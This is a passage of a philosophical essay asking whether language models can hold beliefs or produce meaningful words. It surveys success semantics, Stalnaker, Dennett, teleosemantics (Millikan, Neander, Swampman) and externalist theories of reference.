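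The word "guarantees" is a problem for success semantics because, as the philosopher Simon Blackburn points out, a person with a true belief can still fail if their other beliefs are false. Nadia may be right about the drawer and still open the wrong desk. Nanay gives the standard reply, which is to treat a person's beliefs like the unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations. One action depends on beliefs 1, 2 and 3, another on beliefs 1, 4 and 5, and a third on beliefs 1, 6 and 7. By comparing many such actions, we can work out what belief 1 contributes to them.

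Another problem is that Nadia can fail even if everything she believes is true, because the drawer might be jammed. Whyte answers that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way, and this belief would be false if the drawer were jammed. Nanay thinks this answer fails, because someone can try to open a drawer with no view about whether it is jammed, or while thinking that it might be. We could define the extra belief as whatever must be true for the action to succeed, but then true beliefs guarantee success only by definition, and we learn nothing about where the passport is. The same worry applies to a more recent proposal by Mellor and Bradley (2022), in *Conditionals*. They argue that whether someone acts depends on whether they believe that they will get what they want if they act and won't if they don't. If such a belief is true, the action will of course succeed,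 but we still have to explain why another belief is about a passport.

Blackburn defends a weaker version, on which the truth of a belief explains success when it occurs but doesn't have to guarantee it. If the drawer opens and Nadia finds her passport, she succeeds because the passport was there. But philosophers dispute whether a theory can define truth by success and then use truth to explain success. Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks such a definition connects the two too closely for this, while *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends such explanations.

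Nanay concludes that the theory works only for states that immediately guide actions, such as one that represents how far away a cup is as someone reaches for it. This narrower claim is easier to defend than Whyte's theory, but it gives us much less reason to deny that language models have beliefs. If success in action explains the content only of states like these, something else must explain the content of ordinary beliefs, and we have no reason to assume that it requires desires.

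### Stalnaker's two pictures

Stalnaker (1984) develops a related view in his book *Inquiry*, but he makes the connection with action looser. Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, quotes his definitions, which come to the following:

- Someone who desires that *p* is inclined towards actions that would usually make *p* the case, provided her beliefs were true.
- Someone who believes that *p* is inclined towards actions that would usually get her what she wants, provided *p* and her other beliefs were true.

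These actions don't have to succeed every time, so jammed drawers are less of a problem. The definitions also show why an aimless system would have no beliefs. Each state is defined in terms of the other, so neither can exist on its own.

Stalnaker contrasts his approach, which he calls the pragmatic picture, with a linguistic picture, on which a belief is something like a sentence in the head and the task is to explain what its words stand for. On his own picture, a belief helps someone choose between actions by ruling out some of the ways the world might be, and how the brain stores the belief doesn't matter. In a later article, *Mental Content and Linguistic Form* (1990), Stalnaker concludes that belief states carry information and may or may not contain anything like words.

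If Stalnaker is right, a model's fluent English is the wrong place to start when asking whether it has beliefs. The delivery agent from the beginning has the sentence "The bridge is closed" in its notes, and this makes it pick another road. Stalnaker has this kind of role in mind, and a row of numbers could play it just as well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories allow language agents to have both beliefs and desires, although theories that tie belief closely to the details of human psychology may not. By contrast, the base model that writes the flood bulletin doesn't choose a road, and what it does next would be no more successful if a bridge really were closed. On the pragmatic picture, producing a sentence with the right form to express a belief isn't enough for having one.

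The pragmatic picture makes it hard to distinguish one mathematical belief from another. Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible situations in which it is true. All mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so they all have the same content, and anyone who believes that 0 = 0 believes every theorem. Stanley finds such consequences hard to accept. Stalnaker replies that the differences lie in how people represent the facts, and he tries to explain them by what people use the sentences to convey. Even if this reply fails, it doesn't follow that belief can exist without action. Perhaps action explains why someone has beliefs at all, and something else explains the finer differences between them.

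### Dennett's intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett describes three ways an observer can predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we predict a chess computer's next move by working out what its circuits will do. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed and rely on our knowledge of its program. From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as a rational player that knows where the pieces are and wants to win, so we expect it to protect its queen from attack.

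We can predict the computer's move only by combining these assumptions. If we knew that it had noticed the threat to its queen but not what it wanted, we couldn't predict its move, because a computer that was trying to lose might leave the queen in place. We also couldn't predict the move if we knew that the computer wanted to win but not what it had noticed. We have to assume, too, that it is reasonably rational, meaning that it tends to act sensibly on its beliefs and desires. This is why Dennett attributes beliefs and desires together.

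For Dennett, a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in great variety, and we couldn't easily have made the same predictions without it. A lectern doesn't meet this condition. We could describe it as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, but this predicts only that it will stay put, which we knew already. Unlike Whyte, Dennett doesn't require us to find a separate inner state for each belief.

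We can apply the intentional stance to a chatbot, but even if we look only at its text, we have to attribute aims to it as well as beliefs. Suppose it writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If we take this as evidence of what it believes, we are assuming that it is trying to answer correctly. If the user had asked it to play a tourist who gets every capital wrong, the answer "Sydney" wouldn't show that it believed Sydney was the capital. How well such assumptions predict what models do depends on how stable the models' dispositions are.

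### Using words to get things done

Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, make a similar connection in the psychology of language. They list five things that a person's knowledge of words must make possible, and one of them is choosing words on the basis of desires, goals or plans. For example, someone who asks for a knife because she can't cut her meat has to connect the word with a kind of object, with what it does and with what she is trying to do. Knowing that "knife" often occurs near "fork" is not enough. The other four include describing what one sees and changing one's beliefs in response to what one hears. Lake and Murphy argue that the language models of the time were too closely tied to patterns in text to meet these requirements.

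Lake and Murphy's claim is weaker than the philosophers' in one respect. They ask for knowledge that can serve a goal, and somebody can have this knowledge without having the goal. The woman at dinner still knows what "knife" means when she has finished eating and doesn't want anything. So a model could have learned what it needs to use words for a purpose without having any purposes yet. We could test this by connecting the model to a system that has goals and seeing whether its knowledge of words guides sensible choices. If it did, Lake and Murphy's requirement would give us no reason to say that the knowledge first appeared when we connected the model.

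### Defining belief by desire and desire by belief

Theories like Whyte's seem circular. To find out what Nadia believes, we ask when her actions would fulfil her desires, so we must already know that she wants her passport. But to find out what she wants, we ask what her actions would bring about if her beliefs were true.

A theory can explain belief and desire by how they are connected, just as we can explain what a lock and a key are by describing how they work together. But if it says only that two kinds of state combine to cause behaviour that satisfies one if the other is true, it hasn't explained what it is for a desire to be satisfied or a belief to be true.

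Whyte tries to break the circle by first explaining basic desires without mentioning beliefs. If someone wants cherries, getting them removes the desire and makes her more likely to do the same thing the next time she wants some. A blow to the stomach might also remove the desire, but it wouldn't encourage her to repeat whatever led to the blow. So what she wants is the outcome that both removes the desire and reinforces the behaviour that led to that outcome.

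Whyte sees that this isn't quite right. If a friend secretly puts cherries in her handbag, she has the cherries she wanted, but she doesn't know about them, so her desire remains. If she eats convincing imitations, the desire goes away without her getting what she wanted. He therefore adds that the outcome must continue to have these effects however much her senses improve. With better senses, she would notice the real cherries and reject the fake ones. Anandi Hattiangadi, who also argues that language models' outputs are meaningless, objected in 2007 that we can't say what counts as an improvement without already knowing what the person wants. For example, being able to see atoms wouldn't help someone who just wants cherries.

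It may be better to start with simpler wants, such as the urge to scratch an itch. Scratching satisfies the urge whether or not the animal has any beliefs about it. We could use such urges to explain what an animal's simplest perceptions represent, then use those perceptions to explain more complicated desires, and so on. This would avoid the circle, although nobody has shown in detail how to explain a desire for genuine cherries this way. It would also base all belief on urges, so a system without urges could have no beliefs.

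### Many beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour

Even if we can avoid the circle, a person's behaviour may fit more than one combination of beliefs and desires. Suppose two drivers can each try the bridge or take a detour. The first thinks there is an 80% chance that the bridge is closed. Compared with taking the detour, she would gain 20 points of satisfaction by trying the bridge if it is open, and lose 50 if it is closed. The expected value of trying the bridge is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 50 = −36, so she takes the detour.

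The second driver thinks there is a 20% chance that the bridge is closed, but he would gain only 5 points if he found it open and lose 200 if he found it closed. His expected value from trying the bridge is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 200, which is also −36, so he takes the detour too. The first driver believes the bridge is probably closed and the second believes it is probably open, but we can't tell from their choices which driver holds which belief.

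More choices wouldn't necessarily help. On the usual account of rational choice, a person picks the action *a* with the highest total Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*), where P(*s*) is the probability they give to each possible situation *s* and U(*a*, *s*) is how much they value the result of *a* in that situation. Only the product of the two numbers matters, so we can divide a probability by four and multiply the corresponding values by four without changing any of the person's choices. We can offset any change in the beliefs by adjusting the desires, as long as we don't turn any probability into zero.

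Dennett can reply that the second driver's desires are bizarre. To match the first driver in every choice, he would have to care four times as much as she does about everything that happens if the bridge is closed, and only a quarter as much if it is open. This would apply even to getting a sandwich. When we take the intentional stance, we attribute the desires that something in the agent's position ought to have, and these aren't among them. This is a good reply for human beings, because we know a lot about what they need, but it is harder to say what a language model ought to want.

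Stalnaker relies instead on what causes a belief. On his account, a belief that *p* is also a state that someone would be in, under optimal conditions, only because *p* or something that entails *p* is the case. If a "bridge closed" sign put the first driver in her state, we have a reason to say that she believes the bridge is closed, whatever she goes on to do. He holds that beliefs get definite contents from these causal connections with the world, and that they count as beliefs because of their connection with action, through desire. I think a defender of the view should accept this division, but it weakens the argument against aimless systems. A state in such a system might still carry information about bridges, even if we wouldn't call it a belief.

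### The Weather Watchers

Some philosophers reject any connection between belief and action. Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), treats mental phenomena as things that go on in the head, and doesn't count the behaviour they cause as part of them. In his best-known argument for separating the two, he imagines creatures called the Weather Watchers, who live rooted to the surface of their planet and take a great interest in the weather. They see clouds coming, think about whether it will rain and hope that it won't. But they can't move or make a sound, and they aren't even disposed to behave in any way, because their bodies lack the necessary parts.

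A person with complete paralysis can't act either, but she may still try to move, and she would move if doctors could repair the damage. Defenders of dispositions can say that she still has her dispositions and that the damage is blocking them. The Weather Watchers never had any. We can't identify their belief that it will rain as the state that would make them take shelter if somebody gave them legs and connected the legs to their brains in the right way, because with enough rewiring almost any state could cause almost any behaviour.

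If the Weather Watchers are possible, belief doesn't require behaviour or a disposition to behave. This would refute Whyte's theory and Stalnaker's definitions, at least as accounts of every possible believer. It would also be a problem for Dennett's view, since the Weather Watchers have no behaviour for an observer to predict. Dennett could answer that we have only been told what they think, and that nothing about them would make one description of their thoughts better than another. That is a serious worry, but Strawson can reply that it concerns how we would find out what they think, not whether they think it.

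The Weather Watchers do have desires, however. One that hopes for sunshine is disappointed when it rains. So the example counts against the view that belief requires behaviour, but it leaves open whether belief requires desires. The Weather Watchers have no aims that guide what they produce, because they produce nothing, but they may have aims that guide their thinking. One that wants to know whether it will rain, and works out the answer from the shape of the clouds, seems to be pursuing a goal in thought.

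To test whether belief requires desire, we would have to change the example. Imagine Weather Watchers that have no hopes or preferences and don't try to work anything out. They see dark clouds, expect rain and are surprised if it stays dry. I find it plausible that they have beliefs, since surprise is a sign that they took the world to be one way and found it to be another. Someone who thinks belief requires desire must say that these creatures have only something like beliefs, and it isn't obvious what they lack apart from desires.

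We can't learn much about a base model directly from either version. We are told that the Weather Watchers have conscious experiences, which may be why we so easily accept that they have beliefs. A base model, by contrast, produces a great deal of text, and we have no similar assurance about what, if anything, goes on inside it. If the indifferent Weather Watchers do have beliefs, we can't rule out beliefs in a model just because it has no aims. We would need to know whether its inner states play the role that expectation and surprise play in the Weather Watchers.

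## The view that a function is purpose enough

Success semantics is based on whether a belief helps people get what they want. A related group of theories, called *teleosemantics* (from the Greek *telos*, meaning purpose), is based instead on what the belief is for. On this view, a state represents something because it has a function, and a state can have a function even if its owner has no goals and nobody made it for a reason.

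### Functions that nobody intended

A corkscrew has a function because people want to open bottles. Teleosemantics can't start from functions like this, because it would then explain what one state is about by appealing to what people's desires are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that the theory's basic functions must not depend on anything that already has intentionality. Most defenders therefore look to natural selection, which doesn't require anyone to intend anything.

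In 1991 the philosopher Karen Neander gave an influential definition of such functions. Roughly, a part of an organism has the function of doing whatever earlier parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the part. The pineal gland, for example, has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin. If damage stops Joe's pineal gland from secreting any, it still has this function, because its function depends on what his ancestors' glands did, not on what his own can do. A part can also lose a function over time. Penguins' ancestors used their forelimbs to fly, but flippers aren't for flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection.

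### From function to error

The main argument for teleosemantics is that a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it, and that functions, unlike correlations, make misrepresentation possible. Fred Dretske, who developed one of the first theories of this kind, started from a strict notion of information. A state *R* indicates a condition *C* if *C* holds and, given certain background conditions, P(*C* | *R*) = 1, so a state can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold.

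A weaker kind of correlation doesn't help much, because it still faces the disjunction problem. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains that if we look for the condition a state makes most probable, adding alternatives never lowers the probability. The thing in the sky is at least as likely to be an eagle or a crow as it is to be an eagle. We can't choose the strongest correlation either, since brain states usually correlate most strongly with other brain states. An animal may also rely on a weak correlation when its life is at stake, as when a faint sign makes a predator only slightly more likely.

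Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The state can then be wrong, since things don't always do what they are for. He looked for an example in certain ocean bacteria that can't live in much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, they can follow it upwards and die. This looks like a mistake that doesn't depend on human purposes.

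Dretske noticed, however, that the magnets' function is unclear. If it is to indicate where there is little oxygen, the magnets were wrong. If it is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they were right and the bacteria were unlucky. Evolution favoured the magnets because they indicated where there was little oxygen by indicating the direction of the field. So a function allows for error only if something settles what the function is.

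In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature's states have definite contents only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. For such a creature, no fixed list of nearer signs, such as "magnetic north or dim light", would cover everything its states respond to. The proposal would rule out definite contents in perceptual systems that work from birth, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so even the best learner ends up with a complete list.

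### Millikan's producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan set out a different version in her book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and more briefly in an article called "Biosemantics" (1989). She asks how a state gets used. One of her examples is the beaver that slaps its tail on the water when it senses danger, which makes other beavers dive. The account has three steps:

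1. The splash passes from a *producer*, the beaver that slaps its tail, to *consumers*, the beavers that hear it. Natural selection, or sometimes learning, has shaped the two sides to work together.
2. The consumers' response has a function. Beavers dive at a splash today because diving helped their ancestors to escape from predators.
3. On the occasions when diving helped, the splash corresponded to something in the world, and this correspondence is part of the explanation of why it helped. There was danger near the place and time of the splash. So the splash represents danger there and then.

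Millikan calls the conditions in the third step Normal, with a capital letter to mark that they needn't be usual. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, shows why this matters with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third, which are sensible responses to leopards, eagles and snakes. Suppose that most "eagle" calls come from monkeys that have seen a cloud or an aeroplane. A needless glance upwards does little harm, and missing an eagle can be fatal, so natural selection could favour a call that is nearly always a false alarm. The call still represents an eagle, because looking up has only ever saved a monkey when an eagle was there. A theory based on correlation would imply that the call is mostly about clouds.

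In Papineau's formulation of the general idea, if a consumer responds to *R* with behaviour *B*, and its biological purpose is to achieve an end *E*, then *R* represents the condition *C* that ensures *B* leads to *E*.

This explains how a purpose can give rise to truth as well as success. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream is dry, but the monkey finds a pool on the way and drinks. Its belief is still false, because the belief's function is to match the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and the monkey didn't succeed that way. Similarly, an insect's camouflage might save it by delighting a child whose laughter frightens off a bird, even though the camouflage hasn't served its function of hiding the insect.

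The account also avoids an endless series of interpreters. The splash's meaning depends on how other beavers take it, but they take it as a sign of danger by diving, which doesn't require a further thought with the content "danger".

Most signals belong to a system. When a honeybee dances to tell other bees where to find nectar, the direction and length of part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the flowers. A dance can therefore represent a place that no bee has danced about before. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) allows new items to have functions that derive from those of whatever produced them. An octopus may show a pattern that no octopus has shown before, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus, because the mechanism that produced it has that function.

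### What the frog's state is about

The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. Frogs snap at small, dark things that move past them, and so catch flies. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue consumes it. Philosophers have argued for decades about what this signal represents.

Millikan holds that the signal represents frog food. The tongue mechanism spread among frogs because it fed them, and it fed them only when food was there. Neander thinks this goes too far beyond what the frog can detect. Its visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, but can't respond to how nutritious something is, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. She concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Agar combines the two answers. Manolo Martínez prefers "fly" or something close to it, because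 flies are the natural kind that explains why the other properties occur together.

These answers differ on when the frog is wrong. Suppose someone rolls a black bead past it, and then an edible beetle crawls by. Suppose also that a damaged frog snaps at a pale, motionless grub that would make a good meal.

| Defender | Content of the signal | Moving black bead | Dark, edible beetle | Pale, edible grub |
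|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | False | True | True |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | True | True | False |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | False | True | False |
| Martínez | A fly | False | False | False |

On Dretske's 1986 account, the signal would have a definite content only if the frog could keep learning new ways to find its prey. Papineau used to think that signals have no definite content in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. His later view resembles Millikan's, but he counts only a mechanism's specific function, meaning the most immediate effect it is there to produce. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, even though pumping also keeps the animal alive. If the tongue mechanism's specific function is to get food into the frog, the signal represents food, and it is correct even if the frog is too ill to digest its meal.

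Paul Pietroski invented a story to show that Millikan's theory gives representations the wrong content. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation puts some of them into a certain brain state whenever they see red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory the brain state represents an absence of snorf, and she accepts this result. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. It seems more natural to say that the kimu see red, as Neander's theory implies.

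Neander, though, offers her theory only for the states involved in perception. A thought about tomorrow, for example, can't get its content from what causes it, because tomorrow doesn't cause the thought.

Millikan also faces the objection that a fly does a frog no good if it carries a disease or if a crow is waiting nearby. Her theory might then imply that the signal represents uninfected food with no crows about. She replies that the frog's visual system picks up nothing that carries information about infections or crows, so it can't have the function of producing signals that correspond to them. The reply is sensible, but it limits the content by what the frog can detect, which brings her closer to Neander's view.

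All these philosophers think that the signal's content depends on its function, so their disagreement doesn't threaten the claim that a function is needed, but it does weaken the argument from error. If nothing settles whether the signal is about food or about small, dark, moving things, then nothing settles whether the frog was wrong about the bead. Karl Bergman accepts this result for frogs and compares it to the vagueness of ordinary words, but he argues that we have good reason to think human beliefs are more definite. The frog would still be wrong on every reading if damage made it snap at an experimenter's hand, so its signal can misrepresent even if some cases have no answer.

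### Whether anything else can explain error

The argument from error would also fail if some other theory could explain mistakes without mentioning functions. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. One proposal is that her thought is about whatever would cause it in good conditions, and that she is wrong because the light was bad. But we can't define good conditions as those in which she gets things right, since getting things right is what we are trying to explain. And if good conditions are those in which her eyes and brain work as they should, the theory still relies on functions.

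Jerry Fodor, a leading critic of teleosemantics, proposed a cleverer theory. Foxes make Joan think of cats only because cats make her think of cats. If cats stopped having this effect, foxes would stop too, but cats would still have it if foxes didn't. Fodor held that this one-way dependence makes the thought about cats, whatever the thought is for.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that Fodor's theory applies to an "intact" perceiver, which presumably means one whose perception and thinking function properly. He has a reason to include this condition, since a brain injury might make somebody think of cats whenever a bell rings, and this link wouldn't depend on cats in the way he requires.

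Fodor could say that "intact" just means typical, since some philosophers define proper functioning by what is statistically normal. But if a disease damaged nearly everyone's sight, damaged sight would be typical, and people would surely still make mistakes because of it. Sperm raise a similar difficulty, since their function is to fertilise eggs and almost none of them do.

A theory that appeals to similarity of structure has a different problem, because a map that fits the streets of Leeds badly may fit those of another town perfectly. Something besides its structure must make it a bad map of Leeds. Success semantics explains error without biological functions, but it appeals to what people want, which is a more demanding kind of purpose.

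None of these theories explains error without relying on some purpose or on a notion of working properly. This supports teleosemantics, but it doesn't prove that nobody will find a better theory. Some philosophers also doubt that teleosemantics does any better than its rivals. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation in which three philosophers connected with Rutgers University said the accepted view there was that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. It still credits Dretske, Millikan and Fodor with important progress. The vervet example supports this milder view, because teleosemantics can explain how an alarm call can be false most of the time, which correlation can't, even if it can't determine exactly what a frog sees.

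### Shea's broader account

Much of what people and animals represent is too recent for natural selection to have given it a function. A rat in a maze can represent where it is, although its ancestors never saw the maze. Millikan, Papineau and Dretske all hold that learning can also supply functions. Shea adds further sources of function and drops the requirement that every representation pass between a separate producer and consumer, which is hard to apply to a brain whose parts are densely connected.

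Shea starts from what a system achieves, such as getting to food. For its inner states to represent things, he requires three conditions:

- The system achieves the result *robustly*, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this condition. One that also closes them when the light changes just about does.
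- Something has *stabilised* the result. Natural selection can do this, and so can learning from feedback, as when food rewards a rat for taking the right turning. A result can also become stable by helping the organism itself to survive, since the organism is then still there to produce it again.
- The system achieves the result by means of inner parts that stand in a useful relation to the world. Some of these parts correlate with things outside. Others are related to one another in a way that mirrors how things outside are related.

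Certain cells in a rat's brain fire according to where the rat is. If the rat is in a maze and they fire as though it were somewhere else, it will set off in the wrong direction and miss the food. Shea thinks theories of representation should make sense of explanations like this, in which correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. An account of which cells made the rat's legs move would leave out why those movements took it away from the food.

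Some critics think Shea's conditions are too easy to meet. The plant with two triggers shows why, though it would also need the right kind of inner parts for any of them to represent anything. If learning from feedback can give a rat's brain states a function, training might do the same for states inside a neural network.

### A purpose without an aim

Teleosemanticists agree with those who say that representation needs a purpose. If a state isn't for anything, they argue, it can't go wrong and so doesn't represent anything. But the purpose doesn't have to be an aim that the system holds. A frog may be hungry when it snaps, but Millikan and Neander don't use its hunger to explain what its signal is about. Nobody needs to have assigned the signal a purpose or to intend anyone to recognise anything.

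Papineau goes further and tries to explain aims themselves by their functions. On his view, a desire is for whatever effect led natural selection or learning to favour that type of desire, so hunger is a desire for food because it led our ancestors to eat. He then explains the truth of beliefs as success semantics does. This would break the circle that troubled Whyte, because we could say what a desire is for without first saying what anyone believes.

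Papineau's account works less well for unusual desires. John may want to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, a desire that neither evolution nor experience can have favoured. Papineau could say that John's desire combines concepts that got their contents from more ordinary beliefs and desires, but somebody still has to work out how. Even if this reply fails, the frog's signal can have a function, because Millikan's and Neander's explanations don't depend on a theory of desire.

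The consumer of a signal can be another stage of processing rather than something that produces movement. Papineau points out that some parts of the visual system detect edges so that other parts can identify objects. The first parts represent edges because the later ones use their signals in a way that suits edges. So a state can have the right kind of function by contributing to further processing, although in an animal this processing has a history of helping the animal act.

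### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical copy of him. Even Davidson's friends can't tell this Swampman from him. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from selection or learning, none of his brain states has a function, so on most versions of teleosemantics he has no beliefs. Many people find this very hard to accept.

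Everyone should agree that Swampman can't remember Davidson's wedding, since he wasn't there, and that the house he walks back to isn't his. Dretske tries to make it seem natural too that Swampman has no thoughts. He imagines that a storm in a junkyard produces an exact copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of petrol. Dretske thinks that the gauge isn't broken, because nobody designed it to show anything and so there is nothing it fails to do. If we can be misled into calling it broken, perhaps we can also be misled into believing that Swampman has thoughts.

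Millikan and Neander defend the same conclusion by comparing representation with water. In 1700 people might have called any clear, drinkable liquid water, but they would have been wrong if it wasn't H₂O. Similarly, we may discover that representation depends on history, whatever we would naturally say about Swampman. Papineau instead argues that Swampman might have beliefs without refuting the theory, because the theory only concerns what representation is in the actual world. This defence seems weak if the theory is meant to tell us what representation consists in, since a Swampman with beliefs would represent things without the history.

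Consciousness makes it harder to accept that Swampman represents nothing. If he is physically just like Davidson, he plausibly has the same experiences when he looks at a tomato. It would then seem to him that something is red, which already sounds like a representation. Someone who holds that Swampman represents nothing must either deny that he has such experiences or say that he can have them without representing anything. Both claims are more surprising than Dretske's claim about the gauge.

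Shea's broader account of functions makes the result easier to accept. Swampman has no functions when he first appears, but he soon starts to learn from what happens to him, and what he does helps to keep him alive. His states could then acquire functions without evolution. He would still have no thoughts at the first moment, which remains odd, but he could start to have them without first having descendants.

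### Purpose without a history

Another option is to give up the history altogether. Bence Nanay proposes that a part's function is, roughly, whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's heart is for pumping blood from the start. Abram Demski reaches a similar result in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*. He takes something's meaning to be "what it has been optimized to reflect", and distinguishes two senses of optimization. Something is *historically optimised* if a process such as evolution or a person's planning has shaped it. It is *structurally optimised* if we can predict many of its features by supposing that it serves a purpose well, whatever its history. Just as we can make sense of a chess master's moves by supposing that she wants to win, we can make sense of Swampman's thoughts by supposing that they are for matching the world.

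If structure is enough for meaning, Swampman has thoughts, but many accidents also become meaningful, and Putnam's ant might have written about Churchill. Demski points out that gas molecules somewhere in the universe will at some point spell out "1+1=2". A theory that predicts gas will produce true equations fails in general, but it fits that patch of gas perfectly at that moment. Demski sees good reasons both for and against treating structure as enough, and doesn't settle the question.

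James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, objects that a theory without the history is no longer really teleosemantics. He also suggests a way to separate the two cases. The gas has no mechanism that produces equations for another mechanism to use, while Swampman has a complete set of producers and consumers that work just as Davidson's do. This is a better way to defend the claim that Swampman has thoughts than counting the gas as meaningful, but it makes representation depend on how a system is organised now. We would then need a new account of what Swampman's states are *supposed* to do when they go wrong, since the frog's account came from its history.

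Demski notices that lies are a problem for his account too. Someone who says "the sun is green today" hasn't chosen these words to match the world, but the words still mean that the sun is green. He answers that a society works to keep its words meaningful, for example by discouraging lies and correcting people who use a word wrongly. The purpose that gives a sentence its meaning might then belong to the language community rather than to whoever produced the sentence.

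## The view that words bring their meaning with them

Tom overhears the name "Aristotle" on a bus and later asks his sister whether Aristotle was a Roman general. He knows almost nothing about Aristotle, and his one guess is wrong. But his question is still about Aristotle, and his sister answers it correctly by saying that Aristotle was a Greek philosopher. If the name stood for whoever best fitted Tom's idea of Aristotle, Tom would be asking about some Roman general.

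*Externalists* about meaning explain Tom's success by facts outside his head, mainly how other people have used the name. If they are right, a language model might also be able to produce meaningful words without knowing or wanting much.

### How the name reached Tom

The best-known version of this view comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) divides his account into three parts. First, someone introduces the name, perhaps by giving it to a baby. Other people then pass it on, in Aristotle's case through more than two thousand years of pupils, scribes, translators and teachers. Finally, Tom uses the name, and he refers to Aristotle because his use belongs to that chain, even if he knows nothing about the earlier links.

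At about the same time, Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words like "water". He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same ideas about the liquid they called "water". Putnam held that the word still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people on each planet had been calling "water".

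Tyler Burge extended the idea from the surroundings to the community. A patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. But he is wrong only if his word "arthritis" means what doctors mean by it, and not whatever he has in mind. Philosophers call his willingness to let others settle what his word means *deference*.

### Whether a model's words can belong to the chain

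Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply these ideas to language models in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024). They answer Bender and Koller by pointing out that the words in the training text are already connected to the world, because people used them to talk about things.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, recounts their example of Luke, who reads an article that consists of one sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke repeats it. The sentence is false, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, and it is all Luke has ever read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. But he has still said something false about Peano. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

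1. Luke refers to Peano without having met him or believing anything true about him.
2. He can do so because a history of use connects the name with Peano.
3. The names in a model's training text have the same kind of history.
4. So a model's lack of experience and knowledge doesn't by itself prevent its word "Peano" from referring to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer may depend on whether the model belongs to our speech community, but they don't claim to have shown that it does.

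Ostertag objects that a word's history can't fix what it refers to. Oxygen has been present whenever people on Earth have talked about water in front of them, because water contains it. The history of the word therefore leads back to oxygen as much as to H₂O, and doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use the word more strictly, doesn't solve the problem, because chemists also ask for water when they are thirsty, and even in the laboratory they count different samples as water for different experiments.

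Ostertag is right that the history needs supplementing, but his example is as much of a problem for Luke as for a model. Something must have settled that the English word "water" refers to the liquid, perhaps people's interest in drinking it and washing with it. Neither Luke nor the model has to settle this again if they can take over the word as it is. It is harder to say what taking over a word requires.

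### Whether each link needs an intention

Kripke thought that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. He was led to this view by cases like that of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. When that person calls the aardvark by its name, he isn't talking about the emperor. Ostertag stresses Kripke's condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that externalism makes intentions unnecessary, since people can intend to refer to something whose nature they don't know.

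The aardvark example shows that something must distinguish continuing an old use of a name from starting a new one, but not that only an intention can do this. When a model writes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, nobody has given the name to anything new, and the model uses the name there because people have used it that way in sentences about Waterloo.

An intention to keep the old reference isn't always enough, either. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo apparently misunderstood what he heard and applied the name to the island. He presumably meant to use it as his informants did, but it now refers to the island because later speakers followed him. The example leaves open whether the intention is necessary, but it suggests that a community's use of a name can outweigh one speaker's intention.

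*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) describes a case that is more direct evidence that the intention isn't necessary. A page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copies still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody intended anything by making them. A follower of Kripke can reply that the photocopier isn't *using* the name, and that his condition applies only to users. This seems right, but it implies that the name on a copy can refer even if nothing that produced the copy refers to anyone. So Kripke's condition may be necessary for a speaker to refer to Aristotle without being necessary for a sentence to be about him.

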